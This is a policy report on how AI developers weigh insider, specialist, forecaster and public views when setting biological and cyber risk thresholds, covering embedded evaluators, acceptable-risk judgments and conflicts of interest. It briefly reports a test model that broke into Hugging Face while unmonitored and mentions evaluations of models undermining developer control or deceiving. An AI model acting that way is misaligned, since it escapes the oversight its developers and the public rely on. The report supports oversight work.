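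The decision led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to plan to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities at first. A company that wanted to minimise its estimates of danger for commercial reasons would have preferred a lower rating. But a "Critical" rating also advertises how capable a model is, so a company has some incentive to give one.

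*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when the framework came out in 2025, called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high". Less than 17 months later, OpenAI concluded that a model had reached it. People inside OpenAI, like outsiders, had underestimated AI progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the separate model that broke into Hugging Face during testing. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Few people know more about OpenAI's models than he does, but that knowledge didn't prevent the mistake.

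In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to extend its framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as release, and to involve outside organisations. It did not say whether these would include biologists or security researchers.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This access gives outsiders a new way to check such judgments. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period and can examine its systems, documents and staff, whereas most earlier evaluators could only send questions to a model.

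In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the company's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as a pilot. The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreements include rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes.

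These restrictions could hide the details that matter most. An evaluator might report that a safeguard is weak but have to omit the example that would convince a sceptical reader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial solution in which Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers could at least learn when Apollo had not been allowed to see something.

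In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but argues that the pilot doesn't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's offer.

For misuse, a bigger limitation is that neither of these assessments by AI insiders measures how much a model would help a novice make a virus. Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

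GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside companies, the security controls on those agents, and whether models behave as intended, because outsiders can hardly assess these risks without internal access. They can, however, test a model's knowledge of virology from outside. Internal access could still help in assessing misuse risk, since an evaluator could read the experts' original assessments and see where they disagreed before executives made a decision. GovAI wants detailed public reports at least every three months, and these would be a natural place to describe such disagreements.

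Anthropic's policy also provides for a separate outside review, in which reviewers read a nearly complete version of its risk report and publish their comments. They must state where they disagree with the company and why. Except for confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the trust has to approve them.

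The policy requires these reviewers to be experts in testing AI for dangerous abilities. It doesn't require anyone on the team to know biology, although Anthropic may give different sections to different specialists. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the risks of AI automating research, not those of biological weapons.

A full review is required only if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. A model could therefore cross both of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and no outside expert would have to review the decision unless the trust asked for it.

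## How should developers weight insiders and outsiders when they set a threshold?

A developer that sets a hazard threshold has to estimate a risk and decide how much of it to accept. Specialists and forecasters can help with the estimate, and it makes most sense to ask each group about the steps it knows. But expertise in virology, AI or forecasting doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. For cheap safeguards, the weighting often makes no difference because even the lower estimates justify them.

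### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Expertise in virology can't settle whether a model's benefits are worth its risks. Two virologists could agree that a model adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people and still disagree about releasing it, because only one of them thinks the medical research it speeds up is worth that risk.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the value judgments involved: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing a risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Regulators in other industries have made these choices very differently. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. That is a 100,000-fold range, whereas biorisk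 experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 100 even about extinction from an engineered pathogen.

An expert who counts only expected deaths, regardless of how many people die at once, is also making a value judgment. Dutch nuclear regulators accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 100. The larger accident must be 100 times less likely, although a tenfold difference would keep expected deaths the same. In the 1970s surveys by Slovic and his colleagues, many lay people seemed to share this aversion to large disasters, while the experts' ratings followed average yearly deaths.

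The main argument for leaving the choice to governments or the public is that they represent the people who would be harmed. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, panellists judged AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with AI risks, but AI users and the general public most vulnerable to them. A company also has commercial reasons to accept more risk than the public would. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies investing heavily in safety can lose market share to less cautious rivals.

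*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents. The agency's limit for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one per billion flight hours. For AI, Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept.

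Finding out what the public accepts is difficult. Some regulators have looked at the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving, but people choose to drive and benefit from it, which isn't true of an epidemic. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for public input and for panels of people with different interests. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought broad participation can make a process more legitimate, but can also make agreement harder and give interest groups more chances to apply pressure.

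Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits on risk, but want companies to start setting them now. Major laws take years to pass, while AI models improve every few months. Any company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has written one down. If it sets a limit before testing the model, it can't so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A published limit would also give regulators and the public something specific to object to.

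Governments aren't perfect representatives either. A model released in one country can cause deaths in another, whose citizens have no vote in the first. Governments that compete over AI also have their own reasons to tolerate risk. These are good arguments for involving several countries, but they don't give companies any better claim to make the choice permanently.

### When does the weighting matter?

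In the simplest calculation, safeguards are worth having if

*yearly probability × loss × share of the risk removed > yearly cost*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would cause $100 billion of harm and that safeguards would remove half the risk for $200 million a year. The break-even probability is

*$200 million ÷ ($100 billion × 0.5) = 0.4%*

If an insider puts the yearly probability at 1% and an outsider puts it at 0.1%, the right decision depends on the cost:

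| Yearly cost of safeguards | Break-even probability | If the insider is right (1%) | If the outsider is right (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.04% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $200 million | 0.4% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| $2 billion | 4% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The developer has to decide how much to trust each person only when the cost is $200 million. Even then it doesn't need exact weights, because with a weighted arithmetic mean, safeguards are worth having whenever the insider gets more than a third of the weight. The averaging rule can also matter. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of 0.55% justifies the safeguards, but the geometric mean of the odds, 0.32%, does not.

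The probability in this calculation should include only risk that the safeguards could affect. If 0.7 percentage points of the insider's 1% would exist without AI, only 0.3 points count, and safeguards that cost $200 million are no longer worth it. Developers also need a separate estimate of the share of the risk that safeguards would remove. If most attackers could switch to a rival's unprotected model, that share might fall from 50% to 5%, which would raise the break-even probability to 4%. A virologist is unlikely to know how easily attackers could switch.

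Some real estimates are so far above break-even that the weighting hardly matters. Righetti estimated that AI help with laboratory work and planning would add 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody took further precautions, and he valued this harm at about $100 billion. Safeguards that halved it would be worth $50 billion a year. If they cost $200 million, his estimate would have to be 250 times too high before they stopped being worthwhile. For epidemics of roughly this size, the median estimates of specialists and superforecasters have differed by much less than a factor of 250.

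Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. One alternative is to test each option against many possible futures and choose one that does reasonably well in most of them. The $20 million safeguards would easily pass this test, since they are worthwhile whether the insider or the outsider is right.

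In many industries, companies must instead keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the outsider's 0.1% is right, the $200 million safeguards prevent only $50 million of expected harm a year, so they cost four times what they save. A regulator might decide that this isn't grossly disproportionate and require them anyway, in which case the decision would be the same under either estimate.

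### Should developers defer to field specialists?

Nobody seems to argue that developers should simply adopt specialists' estimates of total risk. The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop came fairly close, since they thought domain expertise was indispensable, especially for judging uplift. They also wanted these experts to understand how AI changes the work.

The best argument for deferring to specialists is that they can recognise a danger that has no precedent. A forecaster who starts from past attacks may miss a new method, while a virologist who reads a model's advice can see whether it would work. Specialists also sometimes have a better record, as AI experts did on AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

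The virologists made the least accurate predictions in the 2025 laboratory trial, and their training doesn't teach them how many people want to cause an epidemic. Predicting how undergraduates will do without a teacher isn't a virologist's job, though, and virologists may judge trained colleagues much better. That supports trusting them about trained colleagues, but not about the total risk.

Developers who defer to specialists also have to decide which ones to ask, since people who grow viruses for a living may give lower risk estimates than people who study biological attacks.

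### Should they defer to accurate forecasters?

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates in his analysis of dangerous research. Jackson and colleagues list using superforecasters, alongside domain experts or in place of them, as a research priority, but don't recommend relying on them yet.

Anyone can check a superforecaster's record, but a professor's title is little evidence of calibration. Superforecasters usually have no career at stake in virology or biosecurity, and their forecasts came closest in the laboratory trial.

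However, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's first 38 questions, and accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to estimates of catastrophic risk. Supporters can answer that a good record on other questions is better than no record. That is reasonable for a question such as next year's cybercrime losses, where similar forecasts have been scored many times, but nobody has shown that such a record helps in forecasting a rare catastrophe.

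Forecasters also depend on specialists for much of their evidence. A superforecaster who has never grown cells learns how hard the work is from people who have, so a developer that stopped consulting specialists would probably make its forecasters less accurate too.

### Should they act on the highest credible estimate?

The case for caution is that a company can remove safeguards that prove unnecessary, but nobody can undo an epidemic that missing safeguards would have prevented. The unnecessary safeguards would still have wasted money and inconvenienced some researchers.

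Koessler and colleagues therefore favour a larger margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible. Jackson and colleagues suggest that thresholds may require upper-bound estimates, while lower bounds can be enough to decide which safeguard to build first. Some companies have taken a similarly cautious approach. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and Bengio and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

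The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The margin must allow for problems such as tests that fail to reveal a model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and attackers who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave such margins out.

If a developer uses the highest estimate, the result depends on how many people it asks. Suppose one expert in 20 would put a risk above 10%. A panel of five has a 23% chance of including at least one such expert, and a panel of 50 has a 92% chance. Asking more people would make the risk look greater even if it hadn't changed, and a developer could get a lower estimate by asking fewer. It could avoid this by choosing a percentile in advance, such as the 90th percentile of the panel's estimates, but it would still have to decide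 who is credible enough to be on the panel.

Excessive caution can also hurt people, since filters that block dangerous questions may block some vaccine research too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. They make no policy recommendations, so they don't endorse acting on the highest estimate.

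A developer can give weight to the most worried people's estimate without adopting it. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that 1% is right and a four-in-five chance that 0.01% is right, its own estimate should be about 0.2%, which is a fifth of the higher figure and 20 times the lower one.

A high estimate also doesn't have to stop a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk limit could instead trigger further tests, or require the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the decision. This seems sensible when a minority of well-informed people are much more worried than the rest.

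### Can trials replace opinion?

The 2025 laboratory trial is a good argument for measuring whatever can be measured. Every group's median forecast for novices with AI was too high, so any weighted average of those medians would also have been too high.

Koessler and colleagues partly agree with this approach. They want developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which tests can check, and to use risk estimates to help set those thresholds. They think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

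But the most relevant experiments are often illegal or too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues explain that testing how much AI helps people with real weapons could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers usually test similar but harmless tasks. Someone then has to judge how closely growing a harmless virus resembles making a dangerous one. Trials also take months, during which companies may release better models, and no ethical trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack.

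Trials can replace opinion about some steps, but not about what the results mean for the total risk, even when those results are clear. Anthropic, for example, needed a risk model to decide whether the benefit it had measured for Claude Opus 4 was too large.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using trials to check individual parts of a risk model, comparing each result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. If specialists and forecasters also write down their predictions before each trial, every trial provides some evidence about whom to trust next time.

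The best policy is probably for a developer to measure what it can, ask people about the rest, and add a safety margin that it has chosen and published in advance.

### Who should judge which step?

Koessler and colleagues propose that separate people estimate each stage of a biological attack, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. Their aim is to prevent companies from producing artificially low estimates, since someone who judges only one stage can't easily steer the total. Splitting the work could also improve accuracy if each question goes to people who know the subject:

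| Question | Who should mainly answer it | Evidence for this choice |
|---|---|---|
| How many people will try? | Terrorism researchers and intelligence analysts, with forecasters to compare past cases | Plausible but untested |
| How often do novices succeed in the laboratory? | Trials, with superforecasters filling in until the next one | One trial, in which superforecasters came closest |
| How often do trained people succeed? | Virologists | Plausible but untested |
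| How fast will AI improve? | AI researchers | They beat superforecasters on four questions, but also underestimated progress |
| Will the safeguards hold? | Outside testers and DNA suppliers | Direct tests can answer part of this |
| How many people would die? | Epidemiologists | Experts beat laypeople on COVID-19 but were overconfident |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Governments and the public | None needed, because this is a value judgment |

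The evidence is strongest for the questions about novices and AI progress, but still thin. The differences between groups in the laboratory trial weren't statistically significant. The evidence on COVID-19 doesn't compare epidemiologists with superforecasters, who might have done just as well. No one has shown that security specialists predict attacks better than generalists do, and the specialists in Lugar's 2005 survey expected too many new nuclear states.

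It is also uncertain whether dividing the work makes the total more accurate, since Wright and colleagues found that building forecasts from parts didn't improve calibration. The strongest reasons to divide the work are that it makes disagreements easier to find and results harder to manipulate.

Companies and governments need each other's information to answer some questions. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. An intelligence agency could perhaps give a developer a range for the number of likely attackers without revealing how it knows.

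Somebody still has to look at the whole chain. If the virologists imagine an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory while the terrorism researchers count people working in garages, multiplying their answers produces a risk estimate that fits neither kind of attacker. A generalist forecaster would be well suited to ask each group what it has assumed and look for contradictions. Murray and colleagues similarly used superforecasters to lead the security experts' discussion of ransomware.

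### Conflicts of interest

When a release depends on a risk estimate, everyone who wants the release has a reason to prefer a low one. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimates to produce a plausible-looking result that suits them.

Specialists may have a professional interest in low risk estimates if they fear new restrictions, or in high ones if they need funding to reduce the danger. Outside evaluators can also face pressure in both directions, because an alarming finding brings them attention but may lose them the developer's next contract.

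Declaring these interests helps, but it doesn't show how they affected anyone's answers. Koessler and colleagues disclose that one author's spouse owns shares in a company that develops advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues, who say some of their panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, collected answers anonymously to limit the effect.

Anonymity protects an employee who wants to give an alarming answer, but it can also hide a pattern of reassuring answers from people who profit from AI. A developer could keep names private and still publish separate median answers for people with and without a financial interest. A large gap would be a warning sign, although it wouldn't prove which group was biased.

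If developers excluded everyone with a stake in the outcome, they would lose many of the people who know most about the subject. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop preferred to separate roles. Some thought developers should produce a basic risk model and outside evaluators should challenge it with their own information. Participants also objected to the same organisation advising a developer and later auditing it. Jackson and colleagues want research on assigning evaluators at random, so that developers can't pick the ones they expect to be friendly.

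The workshop also discussed an international body that would compare independently built risk models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. But participants noted that the panel needs consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates. An AI body would face similar pressure from companies as well as governments.

### How much can a developer publish?

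A detailed risk estimate could help an attacker by revealing which step is hardest and how AI makes it easier. Workshop participants therefore supported giving trusted technical organisations the full scenarios and numbers, and giving the public more general conclusions. They thought a risk model's structure is often more useful to other researchers than its exact numbers, which are also more sensitive.

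A developer could safely publish much of what outsiders need to know, including how many people it consulted, what fields they work in, the median and range of their estimates, and how many thought the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI disclosed none of this about the experts who assessed Astra's hacking abilities.

Secrecy also makes it harder to weight the judges fairly, because outsiders can't tell how much of a specialist's estimate rests on secret information. A few forecasters with security clearance could examine that information and see whether it changes their minds.

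Developers may also hide a danger because they fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation if they reveal it before they have a solution. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that report such problems in good faith. They also cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US created because companies hesitated to share safety information directly with regulators.

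### When should the estimates be revised?

Estimates of AI risk can become outdated quickly. AI matched the best team of virologists years earlier than most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. A developer that reviewed such estimates once a year could have used the wrong ones for most of a year.

The workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence should trigger revisions and that a fixed schedule isn't enough. Good reasons for a review include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, an important test result, and the discovery that a major assumption was wrong. To notice a wrong assumption, a developer needs a list of its assumptions, with the evidence for each and its confidence in each.

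Fixed review dates are still useful because a company may be slow to admit that something important has changed. Righetti proposes repeating laboratory trials about every six months. The developer could review its estimates after each trial, and sooner if one of the other events happened.

A developer could also ask its own panel how different trial results would change their risk estimates, as Parry and colleagues did with their forecasters, and then publish which result would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It would have to publish this before the trial starts, while nobody knows whether the result will be convenient.
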